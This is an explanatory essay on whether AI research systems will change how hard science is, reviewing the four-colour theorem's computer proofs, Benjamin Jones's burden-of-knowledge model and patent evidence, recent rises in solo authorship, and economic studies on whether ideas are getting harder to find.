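# AI Systems as Researchers and the Growing Difficulty of Science

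## The claim, and four ways science can be difficult

Two claims about the future of scientific research often appear together. One is that research is becoming harder, because the remaining problems are more complex and because fields have grown so specialised that newcomers need many years of study before they can contribute anything. The other is that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will become able to do research that now takes trained scientists, and perhaps research that no scientist can do.

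Machines were doing science before the present generation of AI. In the 1960s and 1970s, a Stanford project named DENDRAL inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. In the 2000s, a robot named Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran experiments to decide between them, and updated the odds on each. King (2026), who helped build Adam, describes it in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. Unlike Adam, which worked in one area of biology, the systems that prompt today's claims work across many fields.

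Griffin, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *A new golden age of discovery*, combined the two claims, arguing that scientists increasingly struggle with scale and complexity and that modern AI suits such problems. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) restates the case for newer systems. Both essays come from a company that builds such systems, so they are more useful as statements of the argument than as evidence for it.

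### The argument in steps

1. Problems at the edge of science are growing more complex, and fields are growing more specialised.
2. New contributions therefore become harder for people to make, and harder for other people to understand.
3. AI systems will take on roles that researchers now fill.
4. AI systems lack some of the limits on human learning.
5. So the difficulty of science will change.

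Griffin and colleagues support the first premise by noting that the scientific literature keeps growing and that the US scientific workforce has grown more than sevenfold in half a century, without the social progress one would expect from that growth. The burden of knowledge usually links this premise to the second. It is the idea that as knowledge accumulates, each new generation needs more time to reach the edge of a field. This link is open to challenge, since research could also slow down because the easiest discoveries were made first, in which case faster learning would help less.

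The fourth premise is true of knowledge gained by reading. A language model can draw on text from every discipline, and its developers can copy it as often as they like, whereas each new scientist has to start from the beginning. The premise is less clearly true of practical skill. Google DeepMind concedes that the models lack tacit knowledge, the kind that is hard to explain, such as how to grow a difficult cell line. Scientists can now write some of that knowledge down in instruction files for a model to use, but only the part they can describe.

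The conclusion leaves open whether science would become easier or harder, and this cannot be settled until someone specifies which kind of difficulty is meant. For example, a machine that produced a correct result nobody could follow would make science easier in one respect and harder in another.

### Language models, agents and proof checkers

Most of these systems are built on large language models. A language model is a program with a vast number of adjustable values. Training gradually adjusts these values so that the program gets better at predicting the next fragment of a text. After enough text, it can continue almost any passage, which lets it answer questions, summarise papers and write code. Developers then train it further on graded answers and on problems with known solutions. Recent models also generate long stretches of intermediate reasoning, in which they try and revise approaches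 before answering.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. AlphaFold, by contrast, is a specialised system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. A drawback of breadth is that a language model can produce text that is plausible but false. A Google DeepMind researcher remarks in *Conjecture Machines* that one invented claim on the tenth page of an output can ruin all of it.

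An AI agent is a model that takes many steps on its own, using tools, to complete a task. A surrounding program gives the model a goal, and the model writes a plan and a first action, such as a database search or a piece of code. The program executes the action and returns the result, which the model uses to revise its plan and choose the next action. Several agents can split the work, with one proposing ideas and another criticising them. An AI scientist system is a set of agents arranged to carry a research project from idea to written result.

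Proof checkers, also called proof assistants, are a different kind of program. Examples include Coq and Lean, which verify formal proofs. An ordinary mathematical proof is written in prose and skips steps that a trained reader can fill in, whereas a formal proof includes every step. Harrison (2008) defines a formal proof as one written in a precise artificial language with a fixed set of permitted steps, so that a mechanical process can verify it. Proof assistants confirm that a conclusion follows from the stated definitions and axioms, but they cannot detect whether someone has formalised the wrong statement. There is no equivalent program for checking claims about a drug, which someone must still test on cells, animals or patients.

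### Four senses of difficulty

"Difficult" can refer to at least four things in science:

- *Cost of discovery*: the research effort needed to produce one new result of a given importance.
- *Cost of training*: the time a person needs to learn enough to contribute at the edge of a field.
- *Difficulty of comprehension*: how hard it is for people, specialists or outsiders, to grasp a result and why it holds.
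- *Cost of checking*: the effort needed to establish that a claimed result is correct.

A result can be hard to discover and easy to follow. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, reported that an OpenAI model had settled a question that had been open for more than 50 years, and the mathematician Noga Alon was surprised that the proof is short. Checking a hypothesis can also be harder than coming up with it. Google DeepMind says that agents have made hypotheses abundant, while laboratory tests of them remain slow and costly.

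How easily people understand a result depends on the training they already have. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston wrote that one specialist can often explain the solution of a major problem to another in the same subfield in minutes, while a written version takes hours or days to read. At a general lecture for mathematicians, he noted, most of the audience may be lost within five minutes.

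That difficulty has changed what the profession as a whole can understand. The blog post *two articles on formal computer proof* (2005) quotes the mathematician E. B. Davies, who reckoned that in 1875 any sufficiently able mathematician could absorb any existing proof within a few weeks. By 1975 this was nowhere near true, though for every known theorem somebody still fully understood the proof. A theorem proved in 1976 put even this in doubt.

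### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two regions with a common border share a colour. Francis Guthrie conjectured it in 1852 while colouring a map of the counties of England. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the mistake in it eleven years later.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken finally proved the theorem in 1976, using a computer. They assumed, for contradiction, that some maps need five colours, and considered the smallest such map. They listed nearly 1,500 small patches of regions, called configurations, and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. They also showed that it could not contain any, because shrinking the patch would leave a smaller map that can be coloured with four colours, and swapping colours along chains of regions would then always make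 room to colour the patch as well. This contradiction means that no map needs five colours.

The logic of the four-color theorem's proof is short, but the proof involves an enormous number of cases. Gonthier, in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, puts the number checked by computer at a billion. Readers also faced about 135 pages of text and diagrams, 400 pages of microfiche and the results of about 1,200 hours of computing, according to Appel and Haken, whom Thomas quoted in 1998 in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*. Few mathematicians read the proof in detail. One student who tried to verify it for a master's thesis got through about 40 percent of its first part in the year he had.

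Thurston thought the controversy that followed came from a wish for human understanding and had little to do with doubt about the result. That seems only half right, because Thomas still reported scepticism about the proof's validity more than twenty years later. Thomas and three colleagues (Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders and Paul Seymour) had tried to verify it before giving up. Mathematicians had complaints about both understanding the proof and checking it, and later work addressed one complaint much more than the other.

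Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas wrote their own proof in the mid-1990s. It kept Appel and Haken's basic strategy but cut the list to 633 configurations. It also needed only 32 bookkeeping rules to show that the list was complete, compared with Appel and Haken's 487. The new proof was much easier to check, and others independently verified it, including the computer part. Understanding improved less, and Thomas wrote that the theorem was "not yet fully understood".

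In 2000 Georges Gonthier, at Microsoft Research, and his colleagues set out to prove formally that part of the 1990s computer code was correct. They succeeded, but then had to ask whether they had stated correctness properly. The only way to settle that was to formalise the whole theorem, which they finished in 2005. The Coq proof runs to about 60,000 lines, but a sceptic needs to read only the theorem's statement and a couple of hundred lines of definitions, and can leave the rest to the proof assistant. The sceptic does have to trust Coq and the computer it runs on, but many other people use and test both for other purposes. Checking takes the reader little work because the people who wrote the proof spent five years on it. Anyone who wants to read the proof itself must first learn Coq, which takes a small amount of extra training.

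The people who formalised the proof also learned from it. Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, reports that spelling out every step uncovered new and rather elegant mathematics. Casselman (2008), in *Four-color hypermaps*, adds that preparing a proof for a computer very often makes it clearer to people. But people did the preparing in this case, and a formal proof written by a machine might not bring anyone the same clarity.

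Mathematicians have kept returning to the four-colour theorem, but every correct proof still relies on a computer. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) places it among results whose proofs are unsatisfying because they are too convoluted or give no deeper reason why the theorem is true. The latest proof, in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026), shows that a large map contains many separate places where it can be simplified, while earlier proofs guaranteed only one. This stronger result yields a much faster method of colouring. The proof requires more than 8,200 configurations, which no person needs to look at, and a couple of hours on a 256-core computer. There is no formal version yet, partly because the computation is so much larger than the one Gonthier dealt with. Inoue and colleagues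 did write the argument for human readers, and they used a computer wherever the code was easier to understand than the same cases done by hand.

### Stages of research and levels of researcher

The stages of a research project are choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, designing and running tests, interpreting the results, writing them up, and reviewing one's own or others' work. Scientists constantly return to earlier stages, but separating the stages helps in judging claims about AI systems, since a system can be excellent at one stage and useless at the next. The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) finds that literature search, drafting and coding have been easier to automate than validating results, abandoning weak ideas and taking responsibility for a conclusion.

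Machine researchers fall into three levels, depending on how much of this sequence they handle. An assistant helps with one stage at a person's request. An executor takes a question set by a person and completes the project. An agenda-setter also decides which questions to pursue. The benchmark *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) sorts its tasks similarly, from well-defined subtasks, to work that combines many steps and tools, to finding promising directions with minimal guidance.

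Published scales of autonomy define their levels differently, so the same system can look more advanced on one than on another. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building an AI model for mathematics and search, has five levels and reserves the highest for systems that form their own research objectives. *AutoResearch AI* puts more weight on who verifies the work. Its levels run from L0, research by humans alone, to L4, and a system stays at L2 as long as a person must decide whether its results are valid. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, calls its highest level the "research associate". At this level, a researcher provides an idea and an outline plan, and the agent then runs experiments, records results and revises its approach by itself. The researcher still verifies correctness, confirms originality and decides what merits publication, so the arrangement belongs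 at L2 on the *AutoResearch AI* scale.

Autonomy, or how independently an agent acts, is also distinct from ability, or how well it performs (*Defining AI Agents*, 2026). For example, an agent could choose all its own questions but choose poor ones. King makes the related point that writing a research paper does not necessarily make a language model an AI scientist.

"Formidable" therefore means something different at each level. A formidable assistant does its one stage better or far more cheaply than specialists do. AlphaFold meets that standard, because determining a single protein structure by X-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000, while the AlphaFold database offers about 200 million predicted structures for free. People still choose the protein and work out what its shape means.

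A formidable executor solves problems that experts have failed to solve, reliably enough that nobody has to inspect every step. The AI-written proofs of 2026 meet this standard for some mathematical problems that people had already posed and whose formal answers a program can check. In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the human role in such work can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it.

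An agenda-setter succeeds if its questions prove worth asking over a whole programme of work, which includes dropping lines of research that lead nowhere. King thinks people are still better than AI systems at telling important questions from merely tractable ones, and *AutoResearch AI* treats full autonomy as an upper bound that no system has reached. Evidence at this level will come slowly however capable the systems are, because other researchers may need years to find out whether a question was good.

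## Why growing knowledge pushes researchers to specialise

The economist Benjamin Jones turned the idea of a burden of knowledge into a formal model and tested it on patents in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008). The paper appeared in a journal in 2009 and remains the classic account.

Researchers can respond to the burden by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by learning a narrower part of the subject, which makes them dependent on colleagues. Jones illustrates the second response with the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip. Federico Faggin knew how, and was probably the only person in the world who did.

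### The circle of knowledge

In the model, each person chooses at birth between production work, which needs no education, and a career as an innovator. An innovator also chooses an area of application, such as aircraft or drugs. Each area draws on its own foundational knowledge, which for aircraft includes fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and materials science. Jones represents this knowledge as a circle with a circumference of 1. The innovator picks a starting point and learns everything along an arc from there. The length of the arc is the innovator's breadth, *b*, so someone with a breadth of 0.25 has learned a quarter of the circle.

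The circle also has a depth, *D*, which stands for how much there is to learn before reaching the edge of knowledge. An innovator learns an amount *b* times *D*, at a cost of

E = (bD)^ε

The exponent ε sets how fast the cost of learning rises. If ε is 1, learning twice as much costs twice as much, and if ε is 2, it costs four times as much. Depth grows with technology according to D = D₀X^δ, where X is the productivity of the whole economy, D₀ varies by field, and δ sets how strongly progress adds to what newcomers must learn. If δ is 2, doubling productivity makes every field four times as deep.

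Once trained, an innovator has new ideas at the rate

A · X^χ · L^(−σ) · b^β

Each of the four terms stands for a different influence:

- A is how promising the field is.
- X^χ is the effect of past progress on new ideas. A negative χ means fishing out, where the easy discoveries have gone, and a positive χ means that old discoveries help people make new ones.
- L is the number of people working at the same point on the circle. They partly duplicate one another, so each has fewer new ideas as their number grows.
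- b^β is the advantage of breadth. People who know more have more to combine.

Carrying out an idea takes knowledge from the whole circle, so the innovator has to find colleagues whose arcs cover the rest. With a breadth of *b*, the team needs 1/*b* people, rounded up. A breadth of 0.3, for example, requires four people.

### Why deeper fields do not take longer to enter

One might expect people in deeper fields to train for longer. In the model they do not, and the reason has two parts.

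First, people consider lifetime income when choosing a field. If one field pays better, more people enter it, duplicate each other's work and bring incomes down. This continues until innovators can expect the same lifetime income, after paying for education, in every field. Easy or promising fields therefore end up with more people in them.

The second part is the choice of breadth. Adding 1 percent to breadth raises an innovator's income from ideas by about β percent and the cost of education by about ε percent. The best breadth is the one at which the extra income just equals the extra cost:

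β × income from ideas = ε × cost of education

People therefore spend the same fraction of their income from ideas, β/ε, on education in every field. Their income after education is also the same in every field, so they must spend the same amount on education. This means they learn the same amount, which covers less of the circle in a deeper field.

Suppose training lets a person learn 10 units of knowledge. In a field with a depth of 20, that covers half the circle, so two people can carry out an idea. In a field with a depth of 40, the same training covers a quarter of the circle, so an idea takes four people to carry out. The third row of the table shows what happens to the first field when productivity doubles, with δ = 2 and ε = 1.

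| Field | Depth (D) | Amount learned (bD) | Breadth (b) | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallower field | 20 | 10 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Deeper field, same year | 40 | 10 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Shallower field, after productivity doubles | 80 | 20 | 1/4 | 4 |

Incomes double along with productivity, so people spend twice as much on education and learn 20 units instead of 10. But the field is now four times as deep, so they end up with half their former breadth. Expertise narrows over time only if δ is greater than 1/ε. If depth grew more slowly than that, longer training would make people broader.

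The model measures the cost of education in money, although the evidence for the model is about years of education. Jones reports that a more complicated version that includes time makes the same predictions about how innovators behave.

The same ingredients determine how fast the economy grows. If the population grows at rate *n*, steady growth in productivity is

g = (1 − σ)n / [1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε)]

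The burden of knowledge and fishing out both increase the denominator. With the values in the table and β at 0.5, the burden adds 0.5. Fishing out with χ at −0.5 would add the same amount without any burden. Either could explain why growth has not sped up as the number of researchers has risen. Growth figures cannot show which is responsible, but the behaviour of individual inventors might.

### Three trends in patents

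Jones tracked inventors by name across the 2.1 million patents that the US patent office granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. It rose in all 36 of his technology categories and for all seven types of patent owner, which include companies and government bodies. Of his three trends, this one has the most data but also the most possible causes, since teams can grow because projects have become larger.

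Age was harder to measure, because patents do not give dates of birth. Jones entered inventors' names and zip codes into AnyBirthday.com, a website that drew on public records, and got a unique match for 56,281 people, or 7.5 percent of inventors with US addresses. Inventors gave a zip code almost only when they had not signed the patent over to an employer, so the sample overrepresents people who had worked independently at least once.

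The patent records also miss anything an older inventor did before 1975. To be reasonably sure of seeing real first inventions, Jones kept only people whose first recorded patent came in 1985 or later, when they were between 25 and 35. Among the 6,541 inventors left, the average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. Part of the rise may come from the fall in American births during the 1960s, which left relatively more people near the top of this age range than near the bottom by 1999. That would raise the average even if nobody trained for longer.

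The third trend concerns specialisation, which Jones could not observe directly because patents are assigned to technology classes but inventors are not. He instead measured how often an inventor's next patent fell in a different class from the last, reasoning that narrow specialists find it harder to switch. He counted only people who invented alone, because an inventor in a team can enter a new class by relying on a teammate. He also compared only patents filed within three years of each other. People switch more often after a long gap, and because the records end in 1999, they can show only short gaps after patents filed near that date. Without this restriction, switching would have seemed to decline even if it had not.

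Solo inventors changed class in 53.5 percent of cases on average, and between 1975 and 1993 that share fell by roughly three percentage points per decade, or about 6 percent of its value. The decline appears in 34 of the 36 categories, but it is an indirect sign of specialisation. An inventor may stay in one class because it pays well, and two classes may need nearly the same knowledge. The kind of inventor who works alone may also have changed as teamwork spread.

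### Comparing one field with another

The model's prediction about training is easiest to test by comparing fields. Jones found that the average age at first invention was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, and the averages for nuclear technology and furniture hardly differed. Across all categories, the averages ranged from 28.8 to 31.1, though the highest was based on only 12 people.

Some of this uniformity comes from the method, since the averages include only people whose first patent came between the ages of 23 and 33. If inventors in some field usually started at 38, most of them would be excluded, and the field's average could not exceed 33. Jones got similar results with other age ranges, but those were narrow too. Team size has no such ceiling and varied much more, from 1.41 inventors for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs.

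To connect these differences to depth, Jones needed a measure of depth that did not depend on how inventors behave. He used the size of each patent's citation tree, which contains the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on back to 1975, when the citation records begin. If a patent cites three others and each of those cites four more, with no overlap, the tree contains 15 earlier patents. He took the logarithm of this number so that a few enormous trees would not dominate, and compared each patent with the average for its year because trees grow quickly over time.

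Patents with larger trees had larger teams, and the relationship was steeper among larger trees. Among patents with very large trees, an increase of one standard deviation in tree size went with about one more inventor. The relationship became slightly stronger when Jones accounted for the number of direct citations, which suggests that it doesn't arise simply because larger teams cite more. Solo inventors whose patents had larger trees also changed patent class less often. Age at first invention rose by at most a tenth of a year per standard deviation.

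All of this fits the model, although a citation tree is only a rough guide to depth. It records what came before a patent, which is not necessarily what the inventor had to learn. An obsolete patent counts as much as one that every newcomer must still understand.

Most of these facts have other possible explanations. For example, inventors in different fields might start at similar ages because their degrees take about the same time. Jones's best argument combines two of the trends. People seem to have spent longer in education while their expertise narrowed, but more education should have made them broader if the edge of knowledge had stayed in the same place. Doctoral records support the first trend, since doctorates in all major fields grew longer between 1967 and 1986.

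### Later tests

Teams have grown outside patenting too. Jones cites his 2007 *Science* paper with Stefan Wuchty and Brian Uzzi, which found that co-authorship had risen since the 1950s in virtually every field of science, engineering and the social sciences. The trend is therefore hard to doubt, but its cause is less certain, because expensive equipment, easier communication and pressure to publish would all enlarge teams too.

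Mathematics is a useful field to study because mathematicians seldom need to share equipment. *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics* (Brendel and Schweitzer, 2019) assembles career records for 48,851 researchers over 64 years. Even in mathematics, though, it is hard to use such long records to separate the growth of knowledge from everything else that changed in that time.

The collapse of the Soviet Union made a sharper test possible because it suddenly gave the rest of the world access to a large body of previously hidden Soviet mathematics. In the model's terms, depth jumped in the subfields where Soviet mathematicians had done the most work, and changed much less elsewhere. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* compares the two groups after 1990 and finds that teams grew more in the Soviet-rich subfields, where researchers also cited more Soviet work and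 became more specialised. Freer travel could have enlarged teams by making new collaborators available, but it gives researchers less reason to specialise. The comparison is the best evidence that new knowledge itself causes specialisation, although it comes from one field and one unusual event.

More direct measures of what individuals work on support the theory less clearly. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, sampled 47,959 articles from six fields. Between 2010 and 2022, team size rose by 37 percent and the typical paper's range of topics narrowed, as the burden of knowledge theory predicts. The researchers also reconstructed the earlier publications of 1,316 established authors and measured how varied their topics had been over the previous five years. Specialisation should have reduced this variety, but the measure rose by 0.019 on a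 scale from 0 to 1, which is within the margin of error.

This result fits poorly with Jones's argument but does not refute it. As teams grow, researchers can publish on more varied topics without knowing more themselves, because their co-authors bring in some of those topics. Jones left inventors in teams out of his own measure of specialisation for the same reason. Specialisation also seems to benefit researchers. Nee and colleagues found that papers drew more citations when the author had done more earlier work in the same subfield, while having worked on varied topics made no clear difference.

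If knowledge is hard to acquire, changing fields should set researchers back. Established scientists do seem to face a "pivot penalty" when they move, but they lose contacts and reputation along with useful knowledge, and any of these losses could explain the penalty. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) looks at applicants to doctoral programmes, who have little reputation to lose. Applicants who wanted to change discipline already faced a penalty at admission. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to achieve exceptional publications or citations.

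The lower graduation rate is consistent with switchers having more to learn. The admission penalty was roughly three quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline. Some of those applicants may already have learned more of the new subject, but a good part of the penalty probably reflects evaluators' doubts about outsiders.

### Does more knowledge always mean more to learn?

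A new theory can make old knowledge unnecessary. In the early 1500s, astronomers had to master an elaborate system of circles upon circles that fitted the planets' movements to an Earth-centred universe. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, Kepler later replaced the circles with ellipses, and students no longer needed the old system. If this happened often enough, researchers could have less to learn even as knowledge grew.

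But such complete replacements are uncommon. Physics students still learn Newton's mechanics a century after Einstein, because it remains an excellent approximation for most purposes. Researchers who replace a theory also usually have to know it well enough to show that theirs is better, so only later generations can skip learning it. And scientists keep taking up new subjects, each of which adds something to learn even if the explanations of older subjects become simpler.

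The model is compatible with this objection, because depth means what a newcomer must learn, which can be much less than everything that is known. Jones suggests that a future scientific revolution could simplify knowledge and reduce the burden. The disagreement is therefore about whether simplification offsets the growth of knowledge. If he is right about what the patents mean, simplification did not keep up with that growth between 1975 and 1999.

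Better teaching could also reduce the burden. A textbook can explain in a few pages what took years to work out, and courses need not follow the order of discovery. Jones agrees that education policy can change how fast one generation passes its knowledge to the next, but he expects a physiological limit to that speed.

Researchers can also use some knowledge without learning it. A biologist can work with an electron microscope without knowing how to build one, and a programmer can write software without understanding how factories make chips. The model leaves this out, because every idea in it needs people who between them know the whole circle. In practice, researchers can buy tools that cover part of the circle. They then depend on those tools working as they expect, and if they don't understand a tool, they may miss misleading results or be unable to improve it.

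Critics also dispute the cause of the trends. Researchers could be getting older, their teams larger and their fields narrower because funders prefer safe projects and universities add more hurdles before a first permanent job. If so, reforming institutions could reverse the trends, but it would not remove a true burden of knowledge. This explanation is plausible for universities but fits patents less well. Teams grew under every type of patent owner, and most types do not depend on academic grants. The age data also favour Jones's explanation, because his unusual sample is of people who patent independently and do not need a committee's approval. Longer doctorates could still have delayed some of them, and both explanations could be partly true.

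### A recent rise in solo papers

The trend away from single-authored papers has recently reversed. Alsudais (2026), in *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, measured the share of papers with one author on arXiv, an open archive used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. That share fell from 20.6 percent in 2015 to 10.9 percent in 2024, then rose to 11.2 percent in 2025 and 17.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The reversal occurred in all eight of the archive's subject categories.

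Contaldi (2026) found that single-author papers in mathematics and in condensed-matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, increased by about 70 percent between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. Mathematics papers went from an average of 2.33 authors to 2.09 within a year. The share of single-author papers did not rise in experimental particle physics, where large collaborations make the measurements.

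Knowledge did not shrink in 2026, so something else must explain the turn towards solo authorship. AI tools are the obvious candidate because they can do work that a co-author used to do. Alsudais did not test this, and Contaldi infers it from the timing and from the differences between fields. *Return of the solo author* (Matsui, 2026) uses a larger database covering 26 fields and dates the turn earlier. In most of those fields, the long decline in solo authorship slowed, stopped or reversed around late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, though chemistry and physics hardly changed. This evidence is also correlational, and some of the new solo papers may be poor ones that people can now produce with little effort.

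In Jones's model, people can work alone only if they know the whole circle. The new solo authors do not seem to have broadened their knowledge. Matsui found that they stayed close to the subjects of their earlier joint work, and that their papers were about 23 percent narrower in scope than papers by people who wrote with others. They may be choosing questions that need less knowledge, or relying on a machine for part of the circle, in which case the number of authors no longer indicates how much knowledge a paper required.

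Solo papers have also shifted towards computational topics, where co-authors often contribute labour, such as coding and preparing data, as well as expertise. Some of the earlier growth in teams may therefore have come from the amount of work a paper required rather than from how much its authors had to know.

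## Whether each discovery costs more than it used to

Fishing out and the burden of knowledge would both raise the cost of discovery. Research effort is fairly easy to measure because firms and governments record what they spend on it. Results are harder to measure because ideas have no natural unit. Economists have used growth rates, patents, revenue and papers, and they disagree about the cost of discovery largely because these measures lead to different estimates.

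### Growth per researcher

The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (this is Charles Jones, a different economist from the Benjamin Jones who modelled the burden of knowledge). Bloom and colleagues published the final version in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They start from an equation:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

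Research productivity is the growth rate divided by research effort. If a technology improves by 4 percent a year with 100 researchers, and later by 4 percent a year with 200, research productivity has halved. Many models of economic growth assume that it stays constant, so a fixed number of researchers could keep an economy growing at a steady rate forever.

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the average earnings of male graduates. This gives the number of researchers the money could have paid for. The measure includes spending on equipment, and it gives less weight to less talented researchers if they earn less.

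"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's law as its main example. This is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, a steady growth rate of about 35 percent a year, continuously compounded. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort behind that growth rose 18-fold. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by research effort, therefore fell 18-fold over those 43 years. That is a decline of just under 7 percent a year, or a halving roughly every ten years.

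The size of the fall depends on which spending is counted. A narrow definition of chip research gives an 8-fold fall, and a broad one gives 26-fold. Counting only Intel's spending would give a 347-fold fall, but that mostly reflects Intel's own growth, since it did only 0.4 percent of the industry's R&D in 1971.

Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation for crops, medicine, listed companies and the whole US economy:

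| Case | Period | Rise in effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold fall |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold fall |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold rise |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold fall |
| Cancer survival, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold fall |
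| Heart disease deaths, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold fall |
| Sales of 469 listed firms | three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold fall |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold fall |

Research productivity fell in nearly every case, though some results depend heavily on how effort is defined. Research on crop protection, such as pesticides, grew more slowly than research on seeds, and including it turns the fall for cotton into a rise. For diseases, Bloom and colleagues had no spending data, so they counted publications or clinical trials as effort and years of life saved as output. Counting all cancer publications instead of trials reduces the fall from 5-fold to 1.2-fold. Productivity can also rise before it falls, as it did in cancer research until the mid-1980s.

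The company figures are the weakest of these, because sales can grow for many reasons besides new ideas. Bloom and colleagues also left out decades in which a firm's sales shrank. They found falls of a similar kind when they relaxed that rule and when they used employment or stock market value instead of sales.

Productivity growth in the United States has been stable or slightly declining since the 1930s, while research effort has risen 23-fold. The growth produced by a given amount of research has fallen at an average rate that requires the country to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace. Because national growth includes gains from new kinds of product, these figures are partial evidence against the objection that each technology may run out of improvements while people keep inventing new ones, as electric power followed steam.

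### Equal percentages or equal amounts

These results treat equal percentage gains as equal progress. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, asks why that should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

The choice of unit reverses the result for chips. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about 3 million. Since effort rose only 18-fold, the number of transistors added per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold. The unit matters much less for corn. Yields roughly doubled, so counting extra bushels instead of percentages would only halve the 52-fold fall.

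Bloom and colleagues asked whether living standards can keep growing at a steady rate, and percentages suit that question. They are less useful for judging whether a chip engineer in 2014 achieved less than one in 1971. Whether the cost of discovery has risen in the chip industry depends on whether one result means a doubling of the transistor count or a billion extra transistors.

The yearly rate of decline can also mislead, because some fields use up their opportunities faster than others. Chips went through more than 21 doublings in the period, and each took only about 14 percent more effort than the one before. Bloom and colleagues measure this with β, the percentage fall in research productivity for each 1 percent of progress. It is 0.2 for chips and more than 3 for the US economy. Research productivity in chips fell quickly mainly because the industry added so many researchers and made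 so much progress.

### More patents for each dollar

Growth depends on more than ideas, so growth per researcher could fall even if ideas were no harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, therefore study the step from research to patents separately from the step from patents to growth. They matched patents to confidential census records covering nearly all private US employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021.

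Among firms in the government's R&D surveys, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by the 2010s. Citations from other firms' patents also rose per dollar, as did "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Breakthrough patents per dollar surged in the middle of the period and then fell back. Patents per dollar fell only among publicly listed companies. Many earlier studies relied on these companies, which account for a shrinking share of patents.

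Extra spending also became more effective. When a firm raised its R&D spending by 10 percent, its patents rose by about 2.5 percent at the start of the period and 4.6 percent at the end. Both figures are below 10 percent, so a firm that doubles that spending still gets less than twice as many patents.

Fort and colleagues also tested whether firms' average patenting changed over time for reasons unrelated to their own research effort. They found a clear decline in only two of 18 combinations of data and measures. But one of those two used patents granted and R&D spending, the most familiar measures of output and effort, so that decline is hard to dismiss as an outlier.

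In the second step, patents did not become less valuable for growth. In 1977–1982, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster over five years at a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster. By 2012–2017, the difference was 3.7 points. The growth that firms achieved regardless of their own patents did weaken, particularly after 2007.

Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be gaining less from each other's ideas, perhaps because large companies have become better at keeping rivals out. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas might just be harder to sell. The data cannot yet confirm either explanation, because the estimate of weaker growth combines everything that affected all firms in a period, including recessions, regulation and any general shortage of opportunities.

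Patents per dollar and growth per researcher can also move in opposite directions even when both are accurate. Suppose a field has 1,000 patents, and 100 researchers add 100 more each year. Each researcher produces one patent a year, and the stock grows by 10 percent. Later the field has 10,000 patents, and 300 researchers add 450 a year. Each now produces 1.5 patents a year, but the stock grows by only 4.5 percent, so growth per researcher has fallen almost sevenfold.

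Fort and colleagues report that the growth rate of the actual stock of US patents increased, so it did better than the stock in this example. But R&D spending nearly tripled over the same period, so the stock's growth per dollar spent could still have fallen.

A patent is a specific invention that someone thought worth protecting, so patent counts are a closer measure of ideas than growth rates are. But they miss inventions that firms keep secret, and they can rise because patent offices become more lenient or firms more eager to file. The link between patents and growth did not weaken, as it should have if firms had started patenting weaker ideas. That is good evidence against a collapse in patent quality, although a firm that is expanding for other reasons may also file more patents.

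### Ideas that lose their value sooner

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, leave out patents and look directly at how research affected productivity in US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. Up to 1991, 10 percent more R&D was associated with about 0.1 percent higher productivity a year later. After 2008, the figure was about 0.19 percent. Assuming that a firm's accumulated R&D loses 15 percent of its value each year, they also estimate that an extra dollar of it brought in about 9 cents of revenue a year in the first period and 23 cents in the last.

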